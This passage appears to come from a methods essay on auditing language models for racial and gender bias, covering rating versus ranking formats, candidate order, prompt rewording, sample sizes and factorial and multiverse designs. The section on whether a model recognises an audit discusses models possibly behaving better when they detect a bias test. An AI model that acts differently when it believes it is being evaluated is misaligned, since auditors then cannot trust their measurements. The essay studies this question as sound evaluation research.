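There could still be a small advantage for Black applicants in the ratings. The 95 percent interval for lending runs from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.002. That isn't significant after correction across 36 tests, but it would have been after correction across the 12 rating contrasts alone. Vohra and Ravikiran reasonably describe the rating advantage as below their threshold rather than as zero. In hiring, an equivalence test put it below 0.084 points, just inside the 0.090 margin they took from Lukk's result for Black claimants.

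The first ranking results were too imprecise to exclude the 0.067-position penalty that Lukk had found. The standard error in hiring was 0.090 positions, so an audit this imprecise would show a true penalty of 0.067 as an advantage about 23 percent of the time, and two small audits could easily disagree about the direction by chance. The team disclosed that they added 600 hiring bundles after seeing the first estimate. The combined gap was 0.008 positions in favour of Black applicants, and the equivalence test ruled out a gap larger than 0.052 in either direction. They did not extend the lending or triage rankings, so a penalty of the size Lukk found is still possible there.

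The two studies also focus on different groups. Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, fixed in advance, was whether the result for Black applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. But Lukk had found a clear reversal for Asian claimants and no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The extended hiring result also compares Black with White applicants, although its margin comes from Lukk's Asian result. Vohra and Ravikiran did estimate the difference between formats for Asian applicants. In hiring it was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24, which is far too wide to exclude a small reversal.

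To see what the ranking analysis could recover, the team planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis couldn't distinguish the two smallest from zero, and Lukk's penalty of 0.067 lies between them.

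Finally, the team ran Lukk's original appeals through their own five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White claimants, and Black claimants were rated 0.193 points higher. Both differences are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something about the charity appeals, though this rerun is weak evidence for that.

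### The order of the candidates

Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions in the disguised bundles. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first would therefore create a gap larger than Lukk's Asian penalty. Being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in any domain was 0.049. The difference is too uncertain to conclude that position matters more.

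Rotating the order removes this problem. In disguised bundles, the auditor has to balance the quality of the profiles as well. Here is a schedule for four bundles, where 1 is the strongest profile and 4 the weakest:

| Bundle | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, 1 | Black, 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 2 |
| 2 | Black, 2 | White, 4 | Asian, 3 | Hispanic, 1 |
| 3 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 1 | White, 2 | Black, 4 |
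| 4 | Asian, 4 | Hispanic, 2 | Black, 1 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once in every position and once at every level of profile quality. A model that ranks only by quality gives all four groups an average rank of 2.5, as does a model that ranks applicants in the order listed. This arrangement is a Graeco-Latin square, and both studies used schedules of this kind.

Position matters most when the model has to rank identical applicants, because little else distinguishes them. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore allowed ties, while Lukk did not. Some of Lukk's models still returned ties, in 6.8 percent of the transparent race bundles. Counting those ties as valid reduced the Asian penalty only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. But this doesn't show how the other models would have ranked applicants if ties had been allowed, so the rule on ties could still explain part of the difference between the studies.

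### Whether the model recognises an audit

A model that recognises a bias test may behave better than usual. Lukk suggests this as one explanation for the equal split of money in transparent bundles. Another is that the model learned the expected answer from similar bias tests in its training data and gives it without recognising the prompt as a test. A third is that an equal split is correct when two people have identical needs.

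Two results favour the third explanation. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied applicants who differed only in a hobby as reliably as applicants who differed only in race. When Lukk's transparent appeals differed in why the person needed money, the median model split the money equally in only 3 percent of bundles. The models seem to have tied people whenever nothing relevant distinguished them.

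Recognition is still hard to exclude, because the models also took the hobby bundles for bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier prompts and asked what the prompt was for, either with a list of possible purposes or as an open question. These are the shares that the models identified as fairness or bias tests:

| Bundle | Choosing from a list | Open question |
|---|---|---|
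| Demographic, matched | 100% | 89% |
| Irrelevant detail, matched | 100% | 89% |
| Demographic, disguised | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo, disguised | 74% | 5% |

The list evidently suggested the answer, since models given it identified 74 percent of the placebo bundles as fairness tests, even though these bundles didn't compare groups. An auditor who used the list without a placebo would have concluded that disguising the test had mostly failed. Even the open question records only what a model reports afterwards, which may not have influenced its ranking.

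Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, made prompts look more like tests. They gave six open-weight models descriptions of people, such as a person with long hair, and measured which pronoun each model favoured. The prompts included an explicit instruction, a mention of gender, both or neither.

They measured the change between two versions of a prompt as

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}|P_1(g)-P_2(g)|,$$

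where $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the probabilities of "he", "she" or "they" under each version. If the probabilities go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the change is 0.3. For most models, the average was around 0.5 out of a possible 1. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. The more test-like prompts consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

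Gao and Kreiss also added references to gender to two published bias tests, and the measured bias shifted, sometimes reversing. They decline to conclude that the models detected the tests, since learned associations with the wording would produce the same result. Part of the effect may come from asking a different question. One prompt asks what "word" comes to mind and its counterpart asks what "gendered pronoun" does, so an unbiased model might well answer them differently.

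### A wording check that compared different applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their hiring instructions in two ways and almost reported a large bias that didn't exist. Under the first rewording, their regression showed Black applicants scoring 0.32 points below White ones. With the original wording, Black applicants had scored slightly higher.

The cause was the schedule that matched names to applications. In the main experiment, every application had appeared under every name. The wording check was smaller, so each application got only some of the names. Suppose a script goes through 12 applications and 40 names in order, returning to the start of each list when it runs out. Application 1 comes up in every twelfth request:

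| Request | Application | Name number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 37 | 1 | 37 |
| 49 | 1 | 9 |
| 61 | 1 | 21 |

Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, application 1 only gets names 1, 5, 9 and so on, up to 37. If the list repeats in the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, all of those names are White, and application 2 gets only Black names. With 11 or 13 applications, which share no factor with 40, the script would eventually put every name on every application. The paper doesn't give the order of its name list, so the real imbalance may have been less extreme.

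It was large enough to cause trouble, because the Black names had landed on weaker applications. The averages for the first rewording show this:

| | Black names | White names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same applications, original wording | 2.96 | 3.39 | −0.43 |
| Same applications, first rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 |
| Change | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

The rewording changed almost nothing. The applications that had Black names in this check were rated 0.42 points lower under the new wording, but they were already rated 0.43 points lower under the original, so comparing only the reworded ratings would make the gap look like a penalty for Black applicants. The second rewording had nearly the same averages, 3.05 and 3.48, yet the regression estimated that gap at +0.01. Such different estimates from such similar data suggested that the regression couldn't reliably separate the effect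 of the names from differences between the applications.

When the team compared wordings on shared applications, the first rewording changed the racial gap by −0.01 points and the second by −0.02. When they repeated the check with equal numbers of names from each group on every application, the changes were +0.01 and −0.01. This is good evidence that the apparent reversal was an artefact, but weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the intervals include changes of at least 0.05 points in either direction, about as large as the original advantage of 0.047.

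Any robustness check that uses a subset of the original prompts can go wrong like this. To guard against it, the auditor can compare the average scores that the applications assigned to each group received in the main experiment. If the averages differ, the auditor should reassign the names before running the check.

### Rewording and the ranking of models

Even when rewording has little effect on one model's gap, it can change which of several models looks most biased. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 26 open-weight models on the Bias Benchmark for QA with ten versions of the prompt. Two versions had no instruction, and the other eight paired each of four instructions with upper-case or lower-case answer letters.

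For each pair of versions, they compared the order of the models using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For gender bias on questions without enough information to answer, $\tau$ ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.43 means that about 93 of the 325 pairs formed by the 26 models swap order when the prompt changes. For questions that did contain the answer, the lowest $\tau$ was −0.09, so the order under one of those two prompts did not predict the order under the other.

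Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the lowest values to 0.53 and 0.51. It also made some models' scores more stable. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the bias score on the unanswerable questions, which ranges from −100 to 100, varied by 21.8 points across the ten prompts without examples and by 1.8 points with them. But some other models became less stable.

Hida and colleagues also tried 12 instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a reminder not to rely on stereotypes. Which of these worked best depended on the rest of the prompt, and for some models their ranking partly reversed. A company that chooses an anti-bias instruction using one prompt should test it again in the prompt it deploys.

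Sensitivity analyses should treat small rewordings separately from changes to the criterion. Lukk asked models to allocate money by "funding priority" and then, on a subset of the appeals, specified the criterion as either who would benefit most or who most deserved support. With the original wording, the median model gave people whose hardship had an outside cause $165 more than people who had partly caused their own. The gap rose to $280 when the prompt specified benefit and $381 when it specified deservingness. These differences show that each dollar amount applies only to the wording that produced it. They don't show that the original result was fragile, because a model that follows instructions should respond to a new criterion.

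### Adding facts about the case

Auditors often expect a model to rely less on a name when it has more information. Salinas and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 in a version from late 2023. Each question came with no detail, with a description, or with a description and a relevant number. These are the average answers for Black-sounding and White-sounding names:

| Question | No detail | Description | Description and number |
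|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offer for a bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Opening offer for a car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| Opening offer for a house | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
| Chance of winning a council seat | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 45% / 52% |

As expected, describing the bicycle removed nearly all of the difference, but describing the house created a gap of almost $27,000. Some answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The description gave the house's size and city but not its neighbourhood, so the model apparently inferred the neighbourhood from the seller's name.

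The number also had different effects across the questions. For the purchases, it was a published estimate of the item's value, and GPT-4 offered roughly 80 to 90 percent of it whatever the seller's name. For the council election, it was the amount of money the candidate had raised, and adding it created a gap of seven percentage points where there had been none. Knowing that a candidate has raised $300,000 helps much less in predicting who will win than a valuation helps in deciding what to offer. An auditor therefore can't assume that adding a numerical fact will remove a bias.

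Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that realistic context could create racial gaps in hiring decisions. They swapped names on real résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. Without company details in the prompt, the four open-weight models had racial gaps below two percentage points. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

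When the team removed the language about diversity from Meta's page and retested the three commercial models, gaps of similar size remained. In separate runs, asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For that last test, the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that turning on reasoning reduced the rating advantage for Black applicants in two of their models, from 0.075 to 0.009 points, although they treat this result as exploratory.

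The new context may have revealed a preference that was already there. If a model interviews almost everyone, even a clear preference produces only a small gap in interviews. Suppose it scores candidates on an internal scale, interviews those above a cut-off, and scores Black candidates 0.28 standard deviations higher on average:

| White candidates interviewed | Black candidates interviewed | Gap |
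|---|---|---|
| 96% | 97.9% | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 61.0% | 11.0 points |
| 10% | 15.8% | 5.8 points |

The gap changes between the first and second rows by about as much as Mistral's did, although the model's preference stays the same. This is only a possible explanation for Mistral's change, but it is a good reason for auditors to report interview rates next to every gap. If the interview rate changes a lot between two prompts, comparing the log-odds of a yes is more informative than comparing percentage points.

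### A finding that held

In Gaebler and colleagues' audit of teaching applications, GPT-3.5's preference for women and minority candidates persisted when they changed the wording, removed the interview transcripts, and replaced a diverse school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The similar results in West Virginia make it unlikely that the model favoured minority candidates only because the school had many minority pupils.

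The gaps were not especially large, at most around 0.2 standard deviations across the models. The team could measure them fairly precisely because it made eight versions of each of 801 real applications, so every group had the same underlying qualifications. The team also asked the models to identify the candidates' race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. That rules out one common reason for unstable results, that the model barely detects the cue.

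In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest that the later stages of training, which developers use partly to correct bias, may have caused the disparities. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary of the research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, takes the robustness of the disparities as a sign that training built them in. That is plausible, but the robustness checks don't test it. They show that the disparities don't depend on a few particular features of the prompt, which could be true of bias from any stage of training. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after the later stages.

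In all of the checks, the model scored one candidate at a time from 1 to 5, so they can't show whether its preference would persist if it ranked candidates instead. The way an employer uses the ratings may matter too. When the team applied different cut-offs to GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones if only a 5 counted as a pass, and worse if a 4 was enough. Those applicants had different qualifications and the estimates were imprecise, so this isn't evidence that the bias reversed. But an audit that reports only average ratings could miss a difference at the employer's cut-off.

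### Why some findings hold and others don't

The most stable differences in Lukk's study depended on the cause of people's hardship and their response to it, not on race or gender. Models gave about $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people who had partly caused their own. People with a stigmatised problem such as alcoholism got $795 more if they were taking steps to address it. These differences kept their direction across models and tasks. They are several times as large as the racial gaps, so a modest change caused by the format can't easily reverse them. A model can also use the cause of someone's hardship in any format, while a name gives it no legitimate reason to prefer anyone.

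A small effect can be real, but its direction is harder to establish. The rating advantage for minority applicants, for example, appears in Gaebler's audit of older models, in Lukk's charity appeals, and more weakly in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring and lending tests. That consistency is more persuasive than any single result. The wider disagreement remains, though, because Lukk lists other audits that found penalties for women or minorities. Those audits also assessed people one at a time, so the difference between rating and ranking can't explain their results.

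A finding that survives a mild check isn't necessarily more robust than one that fails a severe check. Gaebler's team removed the transcripts but left a full résumé, so the model still had plenty of information about the applicant. The first version of the bicycle question gave GPT-4 almost nothing except the seller's name, so adding any description was a drastic change.

More detail doesn't reliably reduce bias either, as the house and Meta examples show. It is more useful to ask what the new detail lets the model do. A valuation gives it an answer that doesn't depend on the name, but describing a house without its neighbourhood can lead it to guess from the name. An instruction to be selective may turn a slight preference into a different decision. An auditor can use this reasoning to predict whether a change will widen or narrow the gap, then run the check to test the prediction.

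The best way to compare the fragile and robust findings would be to swap their methods. A model could rank Gaebler's applications, with balanced positions, and rate Karvonen and Marks's résumés from 1 to 5, with and without the company details. If the teaching result reversed in the rankings, its apparent robustness would have depended on the rating format. If the company details changed the interview gap but not the rating gap, the likely cause would be the interview cut-off, and the model's assessment of the candidates might not have changed.

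## How many checks support a claim of robustness

The number of checks an auditor needs depends on the claim. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* bases its claim of robustness on four altered prompts. Hida and colleagues tried ten prompt formats, while the eight earlier studies they list for comparison used between one and five.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes separate measures for what a model gets right under every paraphrase of a question, on average across paraphrases, and under at least one. Bias findings allow similar distinctions. An auditor needs only one prompt to show that a gap can occur, but has to run every prompt in a set to show that it occurs under all of them. This is practical for eight combinations of location details but not for every possible wording. Most robustness claims fall between these two findings.

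### Most prompts of a given kind

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 paraphrases of an instruction and wants to claim that a gap stays within its tolerance under nearly all of them. If the claim fails for a share $q$ of the paraphrases, the chance that $k$ randomly drawn ones all pass is $(1-q)^k$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

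| Checks, all passed | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Four passes are compatible with a finding that fails more than half of such checks. To bound the failure rate at 5 percent, an auditor needs 59 checks with no failures, or 93 checks if one fails.

The formula only works if the auditor draws the checks at random from a pool defined beforehand. Four changes that somebody thought of can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they weren't drawn from such a pool. Each check also has to be precise enough to detect a failure. An audit with ten cases per prompt might pass a bad paraphrase by luck.

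Even a long run of passed checks doesn't bring the upper bound on the error rate to zero. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some models made so few errors on some types of problem that the researchers couldn't estimate the error rate within their budget, though it may not have been zero. They reported only the combinations of model and problem type that produced enough errors. An auditor in the same position should report the upper bound instead of leaving the case out.

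### The same direction in every template

A claim about direction needs fewer checks. If each new template were equally likely to favour either group, the chance that $k$ independent templates would all agree is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k}.$$

If all the templates show bias in the same direction, an auditor needs at least six to pass the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-sided sign test. Four templates give a p-value of 0.125, five give 0.063 and six give 0.031. If one template disagrees, the auditor needs nine in total.

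Templates are rarely independent, though, because auditors usually put the same names and cases into all of them. Suppose there is no real gap between two groups, but the choice of names adds the same error to the measured gap in every template, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and each template adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Six templates would then agree in sign about 55 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if they were independent. Their agreement would be good evidence that these names produce the same gap in other templates, but poor evidence that the groups differ.

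In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues had five models fill in a questionnaire on abortion stigma for 627 invented women, then compared the direction of the group differences with a survey of real patients. Four of the models gave Black women significantly higher scores than White women for worrying about judgment, the opposite of what the survey found. Four out of five is weak evidence if we count only the signs (p = 0.375), so most of the evidence comes from the significant differences within each model. The five models also aren't independent, since two are versions of GPT-5.4 and two are sizes of Llama 3.1.

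Their reporting rule would suit bias audits well. They report how many signs they compared and what share agreed. They treat a single reversed sign as a reason for experts to look more closely, and they give more weight to the same reversal in several models.

### The average size of a gap

An auditor who wants to state how large a gap is, on average over templates, has to allow for several sources of variation. With $T$ templates, $C$ cases and $R$ repeats of each pair of prompts, the variance of the average gap is

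$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{G}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_{TC}^2}{TC} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TCR}.$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is how much the gap varies between templates, $\sigma_C$ is how much it varies between cases, $\sigma_{TC}$ is the variation specific to each template-case combination, and $\sigma_R$ is the randomness between repeats. If the names vary too, they need their own term. The number of repeats appears only in the last denominator, so adding repeats can't shrink the other terms.

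These are the standard errors for five ways of spending 10,000 pairs of requests, with invented values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80 for the four standard deviations:

| Templates | Cases | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 200 | 1 | 0.027 |

With one template, even unlimited repeats would only lower the standard error from 0.107 to 0.106. The auditor wouldn't notice the problem, because one template isn't enough to estimate the variation between templates. The usual calculation would omit that variation and give a standard error of 0.037, about a third of the true figure.

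Most published advice on the number of runs concerns repeating the same prompt. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) ran each data-science prompt about 100 times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, and found that a single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs in 92.5 percent of cases and three runs matched it in 95 percent. The smaller samples came from the same 20 runs, so some of that agreement was automatic. These figures help an auditor decide how many times to run each prompt, but they don't indicate how a different prompt would behave.

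A fixed number of runs is hard to justify. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a precision set in advance or the money runs out. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which evaluators choose a margin of error and a significance level, run an initial batch to estimate the standard deviation, and then calculate how many runs the margin requires.

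The same procedure works for templates. If a pilot suggests that the gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the auditor wants a 95 percent margin of ±0.05, the template term alone requires $(1.96 \times 0.10 / 0.05)^2 \approx 15.4$, which rounds up to 16 templates. A pilot with three or four templates gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so recalculating after the first ten would be sensible.

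### Sampling many templates cheaply

Researchers who measure models' accuracy have tested many more prompt wordings than most bias auditors. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase task instructions and checked the paraphrases by hand. They kept an average of 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another, and ran each on 100 questions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28 percent on average and raised a larger model's, from the same family, by 46 percent.

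Mizrahi and colleagues also compared how different instructions ranked the models. The rankings agreed weakly on many tasks but strongly on a short version of the Bias Benchmark for QA, at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later finding by Hida and colleagues that prompt formats reordered models on the same benchmark. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked models by correct answers, while the reordering that Hida and colleagues found also affected bias scores, which measure the direction of the errors and can change even when accuracy is stable.

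Running hundreds of templates on every case is expensive. The method of Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, called PromptEval, runs each template on a few cases and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ describes how favourable the template is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. The sampling is balanced, so every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates.

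On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the more advanced versions of PromptEval could estimate the median template's accuracy well from 200 answers spread over 100 templates. That is two questions per template, or 0.88 percent of all combinations of template and question. Estimating the accuracy of the best and worst templates took more answers. Overall, PromptEval could estimate the spread across 100 templates with as many answers as it takes to run two to four templates in full.

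A bias auditor can't use this equation unchanged, because it assumes that wording never changes the gap in log-odds between the two names, and the auditor wants to test whether it does. If $Y_{ij}$ is a decision to interview, and each application under each name counts as a separate "question", then a template shifts the log-odds for both names by the same amount. Adding a term that lets the gap differ by template would fix this, but estimating it would take more data. An error small enough to hardly matter in an accuracy score could hide a gap of two percentage points.

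*RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how many templates are enough. The auditor first sets a tolerance, and the paper suggests 0.01 with 90 percent confidence. The auditor then runs a reference model on 100 random variations of the prompt, draws many subsets of each size from the results, and finds the smallest size at which a subset's average and variance stay close enough to those of all 100.

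The number of prompts needed depended on both the model and the test. Across five models and three benchmarks, the variance between prompts ranged from less than 0.0001 to 0.0051. By the ordinary formula, a standard deviation of 0.01 would require about three prompts for the study's tolerance, while the largest variance would require nearly 140. The study's own procedure can't return a number above 100, because a subset containing all 100 prompts matches the reference exactly. Running the reference model cost $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the others. In the study, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, could supply a safe upper estimate for Llama 3.3 70B.

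The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the number of templates. Hida and colleagues use the difference between the highest and lowest bias scores, which is easy to understand but tends to grow as the auditor adds templates. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations with five templates, 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with 100, so more thorough testing makes the same model look less stable. The standard deviation between templates doesn't tend to grow in this way.

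### Changing several things at once

If a prompt has $m$ components that an auditor can remove, there are $2^m$ possible prompts. A one-at-a-time design tests $m+1$ of them: the original and, for each component, a version with only that component removed. The design therefore tests 4 of 8 possible prompts for three components, and 11 of 1,024 for ten.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one input at a time, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) restates it. If each input is a number from 0 to 1, with the original setting at 0.5, all the combinations form a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, the ball fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills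 0.25 percent, so more than 99.75 percent of the combinations are out of reach.

That figure applies to continuous inputs, whereas an address is usually either in a prompt or not. Testing a small share of the combinations doesn't necessarily give a wrong answer either. If the effects simply add up, 11 results are enough to predict the other 1,013, but a one-at-a-time design can't show whether they do. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs. An address and a list of nearby places that can stand in for each other also interact, though less dramatically.

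Auditors like one-at-a-time designs because the results are easy to interpret, since only one thing has changed. Fractional designs keep most of that advantage and test combinations too. Here is one for the made-up hiring prompt, with two settings for each of four components:

| Prompt | Address | Job | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Office | Original | Number only |
| 2 | Kept | Office | Reworded | With reasons |
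| 3 | Kept | Warehouse | Original | With reasons |
| 4 | Kept | Warehouse | Reworded | Number only |
| 5 | Removed | Office | Original | With reasons |
| 6 | Removed | Office | Reworded | Number only |
| 7 | Removed | Warehouse | Original | Number only |
| 8 | Removed | Warehouse | Reworded | With reasons |

The auditor measures the gap between Emily and Lakisha in all eight prompts. The effect of the address is the average gap in prompts 1 to 4 minus the average gap in prompts 5 to 8. The other settings balance out, because each occurs twice with the address and twice without it. All eight prompts contribute to every comparison, so to be as precise, a one-at-a-time design would need 20 measurements, four for each of its five prompts.

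The full set would have 16 prompts. With only half of them, the auditor can't distinguish an interaction between the address and the job from one between the instruction and the answer format. If the results suggest either, running the other eight prompts will separate them. For ten components, a standard 32-prompt fraction can estimate each component's effect without mixing it up with any interaction between two others, and 128 prompts can also separate the two-way interactions from one another.

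A simpler improvement is to repeat the one-at-a-time design from several starting points. If removing the address changes the gap by about the same amount in five quite different prompts, the effect of removing it is less likely to depend strongly on whatever differs between them.

### Multiverse analysis

Besides the prompt, an auditor has to choose a readout, a way of treating refusals, and perhaps an anchor variable. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of these choices and reports all the results. Three lists of names, four templates, two readouts and two ways of treating refusals give 48 versions of the gap. Only the names and templates require new responses from the model, so the auditor can calculate all 48 versions from 12 sets of responses.

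A specification curve plots the 48 gaps in order of size, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. If the gaps below zero all come from one template, the marks show this. Even when most of the results agree, the curve can show that a single choice accounts for nearly all the variation.

Many of the 48 gaps are calculated from the same responses, so 45 positive gaps are not 45 independent successes, and their share does not measure confidence. To allow for this overlap, the auditor can shuffle the names between the two groups, recalculate all 48 gaps, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a median gap at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is about 0.012.

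The share also depends on which options the auditor lists. Adding three near-copies of a favourable template would raise it without adding much evidence. Unreasonable options can have the opposite effect. For example, a readout that produces mostly ties could pull the median gap towards zero. The auditor should justify each option separately before including it.

### Checks that could have failed

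If ten rewordings shift a gap by amounts that correlate at $r$ with one another, their average is only as informative as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r$ = 0.5, ten rewordings are worth 1.8. However many the auditor adds, they will never be worth more than two. Changing the kind of check, for instance from a rewording to a ranking task, could easily be more informative than another hundred synonyms.

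In a 2018 paper on robustness analysis, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach argued that a new check adds diversity, and so support, when it can rule out an explanation that the earlier checks left open. Two checks may look quite different and still add little if both would pass under the same rival explanation. The nearly perfect agreement between name lists described earlier is an example, since it would occur if the models were reacting to the presence of any name.

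Passing one hard check can support a claim of robustness more than passing several easy ones. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be robust or fragile, and a robust finding passes any check 95 percent of the time. A fragile finding passes an easy check 90 percent of the time and a hard one 20 percent of the time. Passing one hard check then raises the probability that the finding is robust from 50 to 83 percent. Passing four easy checks, even if they are independent, raises it only to 55 percent.

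Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, ran both kinds. They asked models to invent user profiles and measured how strongly identity was associated with social traits, such as gender with occupation. There were 16 such pairings. They then repeated the audit with different numbers of profiles, with an instruction to act as an expert in user research, and with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. An intraclass correlation measures how consistent the models' scores were between versions, with 1 for perfect consistency:

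| Change | Lowest of the 16 pairings | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 20,000 profiles | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Acting as an expert | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 0.10 | 0.83 |

Cao and colleagues count all three checks as evidence that the audit is robust, but changing the number of profiles was unlikely to make a difference. Samples of 5,000 and 20,000 from the same prompt estimate the same quantity, so comparing them only tests whether 5,000 is enough. The prompt changes were harder tests, and the results were much less consistent. When the prompt included the instruction to avoid stereotypes, the models' ranking on gender and occupation had almost no relation to the original ranking (a rank correlation of −0.03).

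They also cite t-tests in which neither instruction significantly reduced bias. They describe these as tests for a reduction, which suggests that the tests were one-sided. If so, the tests can't support a claim of stability, because they don't test for an increase. A p-value above 0.5 would also mean that the average bias score went up, and all 16 p-values for the expert role and 14 of the 16 for avoiding stereotypes are above 0.5. The highest, 0.997 for ethnicity and interests in the expert role, would correspond to a significant increase in a two-sided test (p of about 0.006).

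A debiasing instruction is an odd robustness check because it is supposed to change the result. Cao and colleagues also wanted to know whether the instruction worked, and for that purpose a large change would have been desirable. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand whether an added instruction is a test of the measurement or a possible way to reduce bias.

### Judging the geographic study's claim

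Manvi and colleagues called their results likely robust to "any similarly significant changes to the prompt", but they didn't define which changes are similarly significant or say how much a correlation can change before the robustness check fails.

Four checks would be too few even if all had passed. With four randomly drawn changes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent, and the team chose its changes instead of drawing them at random. One of the four also looks like a failure, because removing the address lowered the correlation for attractiveness by 0.16, more than a tolerance of 0.10 would allow. With one failure in four random checks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 75 percent. Putting back the state and country restored the correlation, but that prompt still names the country, so this doesn't show that the result is robust to removing the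 address.

The choice of changes is a bigger weakness than their number. All of them remove location details while leaving enough others to identify the place, so they leave several rival explanations open:

| Rival explanation | A check that could expose it | Did the study report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The result depends on how the prompt describes the task | Reword the opening and the topics | No |
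| The model gives richer places higher numbers on any topic | Correlate the control topics with infant survival | No, only maps |
| The model responds to larger numbers, not better qualities | Reverse the scale | No |
| The result depends on naming a place | Remove the address and nearby places together | No |
| The result depends on the readout | Use weighted averages | Yes, and the effects of removal changed |

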